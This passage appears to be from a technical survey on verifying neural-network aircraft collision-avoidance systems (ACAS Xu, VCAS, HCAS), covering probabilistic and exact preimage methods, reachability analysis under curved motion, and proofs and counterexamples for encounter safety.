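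On the VCAS networks, RF-ProVe needed 15 boxes and 0.3 seconds to reach 90.5% coverage, and about 0.06% of the points in its boxes were wrong. PREMAP also needed 15 pieces and had no wrong points, but it took 12.8 seconds. An earlier method, ε-ProVe, took 0.65 seconds but needed 122 boxes. On a harder version of the wingman task, RF-ProVe reached 90% coverage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, while PREMAP stopped at 79% with 1,002 polytopes after 11 minutes.

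The 99.9% confidence means that a box with too many wrong points has less than a 0.1% chance of passing the sampling test, not that the advisory will be right in 99.9% of encounters. The chance that at least one such box passes grows with the number of boxes tested. If the program tested 1,000 boxes that were all slightly below the required share of correct points, about one might pass. According to *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), ε-ProVe takes more samples per box so that the stated confidence applies to all the boxes together. For 15 boxes, this would mean about 1,920 samples per box instead of 1,379.

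RF-ProVe also takes a shortcut that weakens its guarantee. If a box already contains n of the original samples, the program accepts it without drawing new ones. The tree placed the box's edges to exclude failing samples, so the original samples inside it are not the independent draws that the formula assumes.

Even if the test works as intended, up to 0.5% of a box may give the wrong advisory, and those points may form a single pocket. All 1,379 samples would miss a pocket that fills 0.01% of a box about 87% of the time. These methods therefore cannot prove, as an over-approximation can, that a network never gives an advisory in a danger zone.

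The guarantee on coverage is weaker still. It assumes that the preimage is a union of boxes, each at least k times as wide as the method's resolution in every direction, with k at least 3. With N inputs, the guaranteed coverage is ((k − 2)/k)ᴺ. For three inputs, this is under 4% if k = 3 and 51% if k = 10. The 90.5% coverage on VCAS was measured and is well above what the theorem guarantees.

Probabilistic preimages can still help to produce a proof. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to mark the states from which a controller can remain safe. They use boxes like those of RF-ProVe to find states that the network marks wrongly, check each sampled state exactly, and retrain the network on the confirmed errors. A formal verifier must then prove the final result. A faulty box can waste samples and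 a missed region can delay the proof, but neither can make the verifier accept an unsafe network.

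## Which aircraft motions keep polytopes and which do not

A preimage describes one decision of the network. To follow an encounter, an engineer must also work out where the aircraft go after each advisory, for whole sets of positions at once. Matoba and Fleuret propose a loop that starts with the set of states the aircraft could be in, intersects it with the preimage of each advisory, moves each part as the aircraft would move under that advisory, and repeats. They call the loop exact. The intersections are exact because the intersection of two polyhedra is a polyhedron. The moving step is exact only if the motion turns polyhedra into polyhedra, and Matoba and Fleuret do not explain how to carry it out for a turning aircraft.

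### Affine and piecewise affine motion

Suppose a motion takes the state x to y = Cx + d. Going backwards, it behaves like an affine layer of a network, so the states that lead into a polyhedron form another polyhedron. Going forwards is just as easy if C has an inverse. Substituting x = C⁻¹(y − d) into Ax ≤ b gives

AC⁻¹y ≤ b + AC⁻¹d

If C has no inverse, the image is a projection of the polyhedron into fewer dimensions. A standard method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, computes the projection by pairing each lower limit on an unwanted variable with each upper limit. For example, in the triangle x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + 2y ≤ 4, the lower limit on y is 0 and the upper limit is (4 − x)/2. A suitable y exists exactly when x ≤ 4, so removing y leaves the interval from 0 to 4. Each pair gives a linear inequality, so the image is always a polyhedron, but it may need many more inequalities, since ten lower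 limits and ten upper limits make 100 pairs.

A piecewise affine motion cuts each polyhedron along the boundaries between the motion's pieces and applies one affine map to each part. With m pieces, n polyhedra become at most m × n in one step. A finite union of polyhedra therefore remains one after any number of steps, forwards or backwards.

The calculation can still take a long time. Vincent and Schwager trained a ReLU network to imitate a motor-driven pendulum, then computed the states from which some choice of torque keeps the pendulum within set limits forever. The network had only 217 linear regions, but the calculation took 61 backward steps and ten hours, and produced a union of 958 polyhedra.

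### Adding a disturbance

Real motion includes unpredictable disturbances, such as a gust or a manoeuvre by the intruder. If the next state is Cx + d + w, where w can be any point of a polytope W, the forward image of a polyhedron is still a polyhedron, because the combined vector (x, w) lies in a polyhedron and the next state is an affine function of that vector.

Going backwards, the set of starting states depends on whether some disturbance w or every disturbance w must lead into the target. Suppose the state is a single number that changes only by the disturbance, with w between −1 and 1, and the target is the interval from 0 to 10. Some disturbance leads into the target from any state between −1 and 11, but every disturbance does so only from states between 1 and 9. The larger set is the one to avoid if the target is a collision, while only the smaller set guarantees arrival if the target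 is a safe region. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, make the same distinction for errors in the model, where obstacles call for over-approximations and goals for under-approximations.

The "every disturbance" version can lose states when the target is a union and each piece is treated separately. If we split the same target into the intervals from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10, the separate results are 1 to 4 and 6 to 9. These omit the states between 4 and 6, from which the disturbance determines which half the state lands in. Vincent and Schwager describe a method that avoids this by finding the states from which some disturbance leads outside the whole target, then removing them from the set of all states. Removing polyhedra from polyhedra leaves a finite union of polyhedra, if we ignore which pieces include their boundaries.

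### Why curved motion breaks the rule

Let the motion be a nonlinear map g. The half-space aᵀy ≤ b then pulls back to the set of states x with

aᵀg(x) ≤ b

and the boundary of this set is generally curved. An aircraft that flies for one second at 200 feet per second, with heading θ, moves 200 cos θ feet along the x axis. It ends at or before the 500-foot mark if x + 200 cos θ ≤ 500. The states (400, −60°) and (400, 60°) both satisfy this condition, because the cosine of 60° is ½. Their midpoint (400, 0°) does not, because that aircraft ends at 600 feet. The set is not convex, so it cannot be a polyhedron.

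Some nonlinear maps keep polytopes. For example, cubing is nonlinear, but the condition x³ ≤ 8 is equivalent to the linear inequality x ≤ 2. A motion can also be nonlinear in some coordinates and linear in others, so an inequality that involves only the linear coordinates stays linear.

### Vertical motion

Julian and Kochenderfer update the state of VCAS once per second. Let h be the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, r the ownship's climb rate and a its acceleration, in feet and seconds. For an intruder in level flight,

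- h′ = h − r − a/2
- r′ = r + a
- τ′ = max(0, τ − 1)

For a fixed acceleration, the first two lines are affine and the third is a ReLU. If the intruder is climbing or descending, h′ also includes the intruder's climb rate and half its acceleration, and is still affine.

Pilots do not all accelerate equally, so Julian and Kochenderfer give each advisory a range of accelerations a, which acts as a disturbance. Because a is an added term in the equations for h′ and r′, the image of a polytope is still a polytope. Suppose h is between 0 and 10 feet, r is between 0 and 2 feet per second, and a is between 12 and 13 feet per second squared. The exact set of next states (h′, r′) is a hexagon with an area of 31 square feet per second. The smallest box around it has an area of 37.5 because the box does not account for the fact that a harder acceleration both raises r′ and lowers h′.

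Julian and Kochenderfer recover some of this link by observing that 2h′ + r′ equals 2h − r, which does not depend on a. Limiting 2h′ + r′ as well reduces the area to 33. They could have made the set exact by also limiting h′ + r′, which equals h + a/2.

Under an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", the pilot also stops accelerating at the target rate, here 25 feet per second. A simple model of this cap uses a constant acceleration of 12.2 or 25 − r, whichever is smaller, for the whole second, where r is the climb rate at the start of that second. The motion then has three affine pieces: full acceleration below 12.8 feet per second, a smaller acceleration between 12.8 and 25, and none above 25.

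A pilot who accelerates fully and then stops accelerating partway through the one-second step gains 25 − (25 − r)²/24.4 feet, which is quadratic in r. This differs from the height in the piecewise affine model by at most 1.5 feet, so adding a disturbance of that size to the model makes it cover both versions.

### Horizontal motion and the arc

An aircraft flying straight for one second at speed v and heading θ moves from (x, y) to (x + v cos θ, y + v sin θ). If v and θ are known numbers, this motion is a shift, which maps polytopes to polytopes. But the heading is part of the state, so a set of states usually contains a range of headings, and the motion may not map a polytope to a polytope.

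Let the speed be 200 feet per second, the starting point (0, 0), and the heading anything from −30° to 30°. The possible end points form an arc of a circle with a radius of 200 feet. The straight line between the two ends of the arc, its chord, runs from (173.2, −100) to (173.2, 100), while the middle of the arc is at (200, 0). The arc therefore bulges 26.8 feet beyond the chord. In general the bulge is

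d(1 − cos(w/2))

where d is the distance flown and w the width of the heading range. Cutting the range into slices and treating each separately makes the bulge much smaller.

| Width of each slice | Number of slices | Bulge after 1 second | Bulge after 80 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 | 26.8 ft | 2,144 ft |
| 10° | 6 | 0.76 ft | 61 ft |
| 1° | 60 | 0.008 ft | 0.6 ft |

For narrow slices, the bulge is proportional to the square of the slice width, so using ten times as many slices makes it 100 times smaller. It is also proportional to the distance flown. The last column assumes a straight flight of 16,000 feet over 80 seconds, the longest time to loss of vertical separation in HCAS. A bulge of 61 feet is noticeable compared with the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision, but a bulge of 0.6 feet is negligible.

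A full circle of headings needs 360 one-degree slices, and each combination of slice and position cell must be followed as a separate set. If the speed also varies, v cos θ is a product of two uncertain quantities, so the speeds may need slicing too.

### A turn that is linear

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoid the sine and cosine by changing the coordinates. Instead of speed and heading, they use the two components of velocity, p = v cos θ and q = v sin θ. In straight flight, the position changes by exactly (p, q) each second, which is linear. In a turn at a constant rate of c radians per second, the components change according to

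- dp/dt = −cq
- dq/dt = cp

and this is linear too. The solution after one second rotates the velocity by the angle c and moves the aircraft by

- (sin c / c) p − ((1 − cos c)/c) q along x
- ((1 − cos c)/c) p + (sin c / c) q along y

The sines and cosines remain, but they are constants because c is a known number for each advisory. For a strong left turn of 3 degrees per second, c is 0.0524, and the two coefficients are 0.9995 and 0.0262. An aircraft that starts from the origin along the x axis at 200 feet per second is at (199.9, 5.2) after one second, with velocity components of 199.7 and 10.5.

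The state has eight variables, two position and two velocity components for each aircraft. For each of the five advisories, one matrix moves the state forward by a second, and its inverse moves it back by a second. Bak and Tran store each polytope as an affine image of a simpler one, the set of all points Vα + c₀ with Cα ≤ d. To move a polytope, they multiply V and c₀ by the matrix and leave the inequalities unchanged. This requires no elimination, and the motion adds no inequalities over any number of turns.

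The curvature is now in the starting set, where a range of speeds and headings forms a slice of a ring in the (p, q) plane, with two straight sides and two curved ones. Bak and Tran enclose this slice in a pentagon. Four of the pentagon's corners are the corners of the slice, and the fifth is where the tangents to the outer circle at the two outer corners meet. For headings from −30° to 30° and a top speed of 200 feet per second, the fifth corner would lie at 231 feet per second. With the 1.5° slices they use and a top speed of 1,200 feet per second, it lies only 0.1 feet per second outside the circle. They need this enclosure only once, at the start of the backward calculation, because every later step of the motion is linear.

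The method is exact only if the turn rate is fixed. Bak and Tran assume that the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and that the intruder flies straight. An uncertain turn rate is harder to include than an uncertain climb acceleration because it changes the matrix instead of adding a vector, and its effect depends on the speed.

### The network uses other coordinates

All five inputs to the ACAS Xu networks are nonlinear functions of Bak and Tran's coordinates. The range and the two speeds are square roots of sums of squares, and the bearing and relative heading are differences of arctangents.

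The preimage of an advisory is a union of polyhedra in the network's inputs, but translating it into positions and velocities curves most of its sides. A limit of 5,000 feet on the range becomes a circle around the ownship. Limits on the bearing alone become straight rays if the ownship is flying along the x axis. A condition that combines the two, such as range plus 10,000 times bearing being at most 20,000, becomes a spiral. The motion is linear in positions and velocities but curved in the network's inputs, so neither set of coordinates gives both linear motion and a flat-sided preimage.

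Julian and Kochenderfer ran into part of this problem with HCAS. Updating range and bearing means converting them to x and y, moving the aircraft, and converting back. The bounds they could compute this way were too loose, so the networks in their safety proofs take x and y instead. The preimages then have flat sides in x, y and relative heading, and only the heading still makes the motion nonlinear.

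Going one step further would remove the mismatch altogether for fixed turn rates. Let z be the intruder's position as seen from the ownship, u the intruder's velocity along the same two axes, and v the ownship's speed. If the ownship turns by c radians in one second and the intruder flies straight, then

- z′ = R(z + u − v k)
- u′ = Ru
- v′ = v

where R is the rotation by −c, and k is the constant vector (sin c / c, (1 − cos c)/c). All three lines are linear in z, u and v. A ReLU network with these five numbers as inputs would have polyhedral preimages in exactly the coordinates where the motion is linear, so Matoba and Fleuret's loop could run without approximating the motion. Neither Julian and Kochenderfer nor Bak and Tran trained such a network, and its accuracy is unknown. It would also be a new network, so a proof about it would not carry over to the 45 existing ones.

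Bak and Tran kept the existing networks and rounded the state before passing it to them. In their coarser setting, they round positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and the ownship's heading to 1.5°. Rounding groups the states into cells, and all states in a cell give the network the same input and therefore receive the same advisory. The preimage of an advisory becomes a list of cells, which a program can compile by running the network once per cell. The nonlinear conversion to range and bearing is not a problem, because the program applies it only to single points, not to sets.

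A safety proof obtained this way applies only to the rounded system, which can issue different advisories from the original. A collision found in the rounded system may also not occur in the original, so it must be replayed without rounding to confirm it. Bak and Tran did this to show that the original system is unsafe.

### Where each remedy puts the error

Every way of handling curved motion with flat-sided sets introduces an error somewhere, and its location determines what a proof covers.

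| Remedy | Source of error | What a safety proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing the headings | The small arc left in each slice, which still needs an enclosure | The original motion, if the enclosures contain every arc |
| Enclosing each new set in a polytope | Extra states between the true set and the enclosure | The original motion |
| Linear bounds on the nonlinear functions | The gap between the upper and lower bounds | The original motion |
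| Rounding the network's inputs | Advisories that change because of the rounding | The rounded system |
| Replacing the motion with a learned ReLU model | Any difference between the model and the aircraft | The model |

The first three remedies only add states, so they can cause false alarms but cannot hide a collision.

Boxes are the simplest enclosures, and Julian and Kochenderfer use them for HCAS together with one-degree heading slices. They rewrite the update as straight flight plus two correction terms that vanish when the turn rate is zero. At a speed of 200 feet per second and a turn rate of 1.5 degrees per second, these corrections are about 0.02 and 2.6 feet. They bound each term separately, add the bounds, and bound the result again after rotating it into the ownship's new frame. Bounding the terms separately ignores the fact that the cosine and sine of the same heading cannot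 both be at their maximum.

Repeated boxing during a turn overestimates the set of possible positions, because an upright box must be larger than a tilted box to contain it. If a square of possible positions, 100 feet on each side, rotates by 3° each second, enclosing it in a new upright square each second makes the side about 5% longer every time. After 30 seconds, the square has made a quarter turn and the side of the enclosing square has grown to 444 feet. The true set is again an upright square with sides of 100 feet, and carrying a polytope through the exact linear map would give that result.

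The same effect limits current tools. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program that reports each reachable set as an upright box. On a benchmark with a simple vehicle that steers by changing its heading, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and an older tool, CORA, took 13. CORA uses zonotopes, which are polytopes built by adding line segments, and these can rotate with the motion. The researchers think this is probably why CORA was faster. On a six-variable attitude control problem, however, CLIPPER succeeded in 3.5 seconds and CORA reached no conclusion.

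### Linear bounds on the motion

An engineer can enclose the motion instead of the sets, as Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) do in *Polyhedral Enclosures* using secants and tangents. Between −30° and 30° the cosine curves downwards, so a secant joining two of its points lies below the curve between them, and a tangent lies above it. A single secant across this range gives a lower bound on 200 cos θ of 173.2 feet everywhere, and the largest gap is the 26.8 feet found earlier. Two secants that meet at 0° reduce the largest gap to 6.6 feet.

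If the speed varies too, the method must also bound the product of speed and cosine. Joining known values with straight lines is not enough, because a product is not affine in its two factors. For example, 0 × 0 is 0 and 1 × 1 is 1, so a straight line between them gives ½ at the midpoint, but ½ × ½ is ¼. The method bounds each factor on a grid, combines the bounds at the grid points, and joins the results with triangles above and below the true surface.

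A solver can then treat the motion and the network as one problem, since both consist of linear pieces. Variables that are 0 or 1 encode which piece of the motion applies and the state of each ReLU, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. Rober and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual source of error. For linear motion, they use fast linear bounds on the network, which introduce the first error. For nonlinear motion, their program represents the ReLU network exactly, so the first error comes from the aircraft's motion.

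Their backward calculation for nonlinear motion has four steps.

1. Bound the motion with linear pieces over the whole range of states.
2. Ignore the network and find a box around all states from which some permitted control could reach the target.
3. Bound the motion again, more tightly, over this smaller box, and add the network.
4. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable that still leads to the target. These limits form the final box.

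For a longer encounter, the program can repeat the procedure with each box as the next target, but the excess in one box enlarges the boxes for all earlier time steps. It can also include several time steps in one problem and compute a box only at the end, which gives tighter results but takes longer. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the names "concrete" and "symbolic" for the same two options in forward calculations. Rober and colleagues combine them, running several single steps and then one longer calculation to remove some of the accumulated excess.

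According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), computing the backward set directly is not yet feasible for nonlinear motion at any useful scale. The paper's method starts with a box that contains the backward set, then looks for the largest part of the box whose over-approximated forward image stays inside the target. This part is an under-approximation of the backward set.

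Forward calculations have become much faster. On the steering benchmark, the mixed-integer program from *Polyhedral Enclosures* took 3,941 seconds, about 50 times as long as CLIPPER. CLIPPER computes linear bounds on graphics processors and tightens them by splitting the problem wherever this helps most, including at intermediate time steps. With the same number of splits, this method made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states. CLIPPER also computed the reachable sets of a 12-variable aeroplane model in 14.6 seconds. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five tools it was compared with solved the 12-variable quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem.

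### Replacing the motion with a ReLU network

The last remedy makes everything piecewise affine by training a ReLU network to imitate the motion. Vincent and Schwager apply it to an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, steered by a network that sees images from a camera on the wing. The state consists of the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. In the physical model,

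- dp/dt = v sin θ
- dθ/dt = (v/L) tan u

where u is the rudder angle and L is a fixed length. They trained a network to predict the next state five times per second. Since no formula gives the camera image for each state, they used another network, adapted from earlier research, that generates a small image from p and θ. It had learned from pictures made with a flight simulator.

Chaining the image network, the controller and the motion network gives a single ReLU network that maps each state to the next. For distances up to 5 metres and heading errors up to 15° on either side, this network has 93,298 linear regions, which Reachable Polyhedral Marching took 44 hours to list.

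Vincent and Schwager then looked for fixed points, where the state stays the same from one step to the next. Finding them inside each linear region only requires solving a small set of linear equations. They found two stable fixed points and one unstable one. Around each stable point they computed a small polyhedron from which the state converges to that point, and they extended it backwards through 51 steps, or about ten seconds of taxiing. This gave two regions of attraction, each a set of states that all eventually settle at the same fixed point. Together the regions consist of 13,805 polyhedra, even though the program merged polyhedra after every step.

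In the physical model, p stays constant only if the heading error is zero, so the two stable points correspond to two different distances from the centreline. If the learned model is close to the physical one, the controller would let the aircraft settle off the centreline from some starting states.

These regions are exact for the chained network but not guaranteed for the aircraft, because the calculation does not bound the difference between the learned and physical motion, or between the generated images and those a camera would record. In another example, Vincent and Schwager plot the regions of attraction of a learned oscillator against the true boundary, and the regions approach it as the number of steps grows. This is encouraging, but it covers only one system, whose true boundary is known.

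If the model's error were bounded, the result would apply to the aircraft itself. An engineer could add the error as a polytope of disturbances, and the sets would remain unions of polyhedra. The guarantee would be weaker, because a persistent disturbance can keep the aircraft from settling at a point, so one could prove only that it stays near one. Bounding the error looks feasible for the motion, because the sine of an angle differs from the angle itself by at most about 1% up to 15°, so the model has to approximate a nearly straight curve. It is harder for the camera, because the images also depend on light, weather and the state of the runway, which p and θ do not include.

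## Proving that the aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter

The five ACAS Xu networks that handle encounters at the same altitude all satisfy properties 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead. Yet Bak and Tran found starting positions from which these networks steer the ownship into a near mid-air collision. This is possible because each property concerns a single decision, while a collision results from a sequence of them. For example, a left turn and a right turn ten seconds later can each be reasonable when chosen, but together they may put the ownship back in the intruder's path.

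Networks can also fail open-loop checks and still be safe. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues studied networks trained on an early table for small drones. They sampled regions where the table gives the same advisory at every grid point and measured how much of each region the network provably gives that advisory in. The median over 45 networks was 99.7%, but for one network the figure was only 67%. They still proved that the complete set of networks avoids collisions at one pair of aircraft speeds.

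A proof about a whole encounter combines the networks with a model of how the aircraft move, and it can run forward or backward in time. A forward proof starts with every state in which an encounter can begin and computes the set of states reachable one second later, then two seconds later, and so on. The aircraft are safe if none of these sets contains a near mid-air collision. A backward proof starts with the near mid-air collisions and computes the states that lead to them. The aircraft are safe if no encounter can begin in any of those states.

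### Following cells forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer introduced a six-step forward method in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) and then applied it to VCAS and HCAS.

1. Divide the state space into small boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell and each network, list every advisory that the network could issue somewhere in the cell. A verifier called ReluVal, which computes bounds on the scores, answers one query per advisory.
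3. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin. For HCAS, these are all the cells with 80 seconds left until vertical separation is lost.
4. For each marked cell and each advisory on its list, compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
5. Mark the cells that overlap any of these regions. They form the reachable set for the next second.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the reachable set includes a near mid-air collision or stops changing.

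If the set stops changing without including a collision, the system is safe at all later times, because repeating the steps would give the same set. At every step the method also adds the cells at the edge of the sensing range, since a new intruder can appear there at any moment.

A one-dimensional example shows how the method loses precision. Let h be the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, and suppose the network advises a descent when h is positive and a climb when it is negative. Either manoeuvre increases their separation by 50 feet per second, so the aircraft are at least 50 feet apart after one second and at least 100 feet apart after two.

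Suppose the method divides the altitudes into 40-foot cells, one of which runs from −20 to 20. Both advisories can occur in that cell, so the method moves the whole cell 50 feet in each direction, to the ranges from 30 to 70 and from −70 to −30. The first range overlaps the cell from 20 to 60, so the method counts all of that cell as reachable. It can therefore guarantee only 20 feet of separation after one second and 60 after two. With 10-foot cells, the guarantee after two seconds is 95 feet, still short of the required 100.

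The extra states come from applying both advisories to the whole cell and from rounding each result up to whole cells. Both errors only add states, so a proof of safety remains valid.

### Results for VCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer divided the VCAS state space into 653,600 cells, with the smallest cells where the aircraft are at similar altitudes. ReluVal completed 52.5 million queries in 5.5 processor-hours. They assume that the intruder flies level and that the pilot responds to each advisory immediately. The pilot accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared for ordinary climb and descent advisories, and at exactly 13.4 feet per second squared for strengthened ones. Under "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate at up to 3 feet per second squared in either direction.

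Under these assumptions, VCAS is safe. The aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when horizontal separation is lost. The calculation has to continue after that because the intruder could be flying alongside at the same speed. The reachable set stops changing 29 seconds later, with a minimum separation of 530 feet.

Real pilots do not accelerate so precisely, so the researchers widened every range by an amount δ in both directions.

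| δ (ft/s²) | Guaranteed separation when horizontal separation is lost | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | no |

A δ of 4 covers every acceleration that the score table's designers assumed for a pilot following a climb or descent advisory, but not every acceleration they assumed under "clear of conflict", when the pilot may accelerate by up to 10.7 in either direction. Even with δ at 5, the proof allows only accelerations up to 8. The proof's failure at a δ of 6 does not show that VCAS is unsafe, because the method's over-approximation could have caused it.

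A slow pilot is a more serious problem. To model a delay of up to three seconds, the researchers let the pilot follow any recent advisory instead of the newest one. The method then found reachable collisions, even with δ at 0. For example, if the intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent. A pilot still following an older advisory climbs past the intruder, so the network reverses to a climb, but the pilot may only now begin the descent. The researchers added a rule that blocks a second reversal and could then prove safety again, for the network and the rule together.

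### Results for HCAS

HCAS needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. In the basic proof, the intruder does not turn and the ownship turns at exactly the assumed rate, which is 3.5 degrees per second for a strong turn. This is faster than the middle of the range used to build the score table, 3 degrees per second.

The proof guarantees that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart horizontally, about twice the required 500. The reachable set stopped changing 115 seconds after vertical separation was lost. The method checks positions only once per second, but the margin also covers the moments in between, because the aircraft close at no more than 385 feet per second at the fixed speeds of HCAS.

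The proof depends heavily on its assumptions:

- **Turn rates.** Allowing even slightly inexact turns made a collision reachable. The researchers lowered the penalty for alerting and retrained the networks, which could then tolerate errors of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often.
- **Equal speeds.** The method could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. No proof is possible in general if the intruder can fly and turn at least as well as the ownship, since it could chase the ownship into a collision.
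- **Sensor error.** With position errors of up to 5% of the range, the queries took about 100 times as long. Many cells then allowed both strong left and strong right, so the system could in theory alternate between them until the aircraft collided.
- **Late detection.** The proof works if the intruder is at least 24 seconds from being able to come within 2,000 feet of a straight-flying ownship. It fails with 20 seconds.

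Irfan and colleagues applied the same method to the drone networks and to the table that the networks imitate. The ownship flew at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142. The proof was inconclusive with a grid of 6.9 million cells, but a grid of 34.6 million guaranteed a separation of 1,000 feet for the networks and 781 feet for the table. With turn-rate errors of 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation was 819 feet for the networks, but it fell to 410 feet for the table, and the table's proof failed. With errors of 0.2 degrees per second, both proofs failed. A regulator who accepts the table could find this comparison useful, because the proof succeeded for the networks in every case where it succeeded for the table.

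### Moving each advisory's exact region

Matoba and Fleuret criticize the cell method because a cell that straddles the boundary between two advisories receives both, as in the one-dimensional example. They divided each of the three inputs of a simplified horizontal network into g equal parts and counted the cells whose eight corners do not all receive the same advisory. The table gives these cells as a share of all g³ cells, and its last column shows 2/g for comparison.

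| Divisions per input, g | Share of cells that straddle | All cells, g³ | Straddling cells | 2/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.13% | 64,000 | 3,282 | 5.00% |
| 80 | 2.53% | 512,000 | 12,964 | 2.50% |
| 120 | 1.68% | 1,728,000 | 29,048 | 1.67% |
| 160 | 1.27% | 4,096,000 | 51,896 | 1.25% |
| 200 | 1.01% | 8,000,000 | 80,400 | 1.00% |

With g cells along each axis, the share of cells that contain more than one advisory is close to 2/g. A boundary between advisories is a surface, so the number of cells it crosses grows with g², while the total number of cells grows with g³. Halving the share therefore takes eight times as many cells, and reducing it to 0.1% would take about 8 billion. The true shares are somewhat higher, because a small region with a different advisory can lie inside a cell without touching its corners.

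Matoba and Fleuret warn that a 1% excess at one step can grow over an encounter. The harm depends on where the cells lie. An extra advisory may make no difference far from the intruder, but on a boundary between strong left and strong right it can make a proof fail, as the sensor-error test suggests. Julian and Kochenderfer used smaller cells near the ownship and could prove HCAS safe despite the straddling cells.

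Their alternative, the loop outlined in the previous section, computes the preimage of each advisory once and reuses it at every step. Let Pᵢ be the preimage of advisory i, and let Ψ(i, S) be the set of states that can follow from a set S under that advisory. If R is the current reachable set, the next one is

R′ = Ψ(1, P₁ ∩ R) ∪ … ∪ Ψ(5, P₅ ∩ R)

In the one-dimensional example, the preimage of "descend" is h ≥ 0 and the preimage of "climb" is h ≤ 0. Moving each region by 50 feet gives exactly the states in which the aircraft are at least 50 feet apart, and a second step increases this to at least 100 feet. The proof therefore succeeds, whereas it failed with 10-foot cells. Cells with an edge at h = 0 would also have worked, but the boundaries of a real network run at many angles and rarely follow a grid.

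Matoba and Fleuret call the algorithm exact, meaning that it "will never wrongly say that a state can be reached". This is true only if Ψ is also exact, and polyhedra cannot represent the motion in HCAS exactly. If the algorithm used Julian and Kochenderfer's boxes for the motion, it would remove the excess due to straddling cells but would still include some states that the aircraft cannot reach, because the boxes only approximate the motion.

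The number of pieces could also grow exponentially. If the five preimages consist of 1,000 polyhedra in total, a single starting polyhedron can become up to 1,000 pieces after one second and a million after two. Many intersections would be empty, and a program could merge some of the other pieces, but unlike the cell method, this method has no fixed limit on their number. Matoba and Fleuret's estimate of the computing time counts the five preimages and assumes that all later intersections and movements are fast.

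The published algorithm would need other changes to handle HCAS. It assumes a single network, whereas HCAS switches among 40, which would require 200 preimages and a separate reachable set for each previous advisory. It also does not add new intruders at the edge of the sensing range. It stops when it reaches an unsafe state, when two successive reachable sets are equal, or at a time limit. Exact sets may never become equal, for example if every step halves the distance to a point and the sets keep shrinking. The algorithm then runs until the time limit, and its result does not cover any later time. Stopping when the new set lies inside the previous one would solve this.

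Matoba and Fleuret's paper contains a plot of the advisories at one heading but no completed analysis of an encounter. It is therefore unknown whether the algorithm would be faster or more precise than cells in practice.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the original 45 ACAS Xu networks are safe over their full range of speeds and angles. As the previous section described, they round the aircraft's state before passing it to the network and use coordinates in which turns are linear. The algorithm then works backwards.

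1. Divide the near mid-air collisions into small sets. The intruder is at the origin, flying east. Each set has its own range of ownship positions, speeds and headings, a previous advisory, and either a constant or a closing altitude gap.
2. Move a set back by one second, reversing the motion under its previous advisory.
3. List the rounded states that overlap the result and run the network on each. Keep those for which it really issues that advisory. Repeat this for all five advisories that could have come before, since they determine which network was running.
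4. If a remaining state puts the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, an encounter can begin there and end in a collision.
5. Otherwise, continue backwards from the remaining states. If the network issued the required advisory for every rounded state, the set can stay whole. If not, split it along the cell boundaries.
6. When no earlier states remain, the original set of collisions is unreachable.

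This calculation is exact for the rounded system. When it finds a path to a collision, Bak and Tran replay the path without rounding. If the collision disappears, they halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

The assumptions favour the networks. The sensors are perfect, both speeds are constant, and the intruder never turns. The ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once, flying straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict". A usable system would have to cope with much harder conditions, so a collision under these is strong evidence against the networks.

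### Collisions in the original networks

With the coarser rounding from the previous section, the program had 1,267,200 sets to check. On a server with 128 virtual processors, it usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replay confirmed the collision in the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail.

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Altitudes | Separation at collision | What the system does |
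|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | same | 309 ft | Turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but too gently |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | same | 254 ft | Turns back into the intruder's path |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | converging, 75 seconds apart at the start | 498.5 ft | Keeps turning right until the collision |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | same | under 500 ft | Switches from weak left to strong right near the end |

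Bak and Tran suggest that a longer sensing range might help in the first case, but the printed starting state shows that the existing range was sufficient. At 140 feet per second, a strong turn has a radius of about 2,700 feet. If the ownship had held such a turn in either direction from its first alert, it would have stayed at least 2,500 feet from the intruder's path.

The second case is worse because the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving clear of its path. If both aircraft flew straight on from the printed starting state, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. Instead, the network advises a right turn for most of the next minute. A system can reduce the total number of collisions in simulation and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

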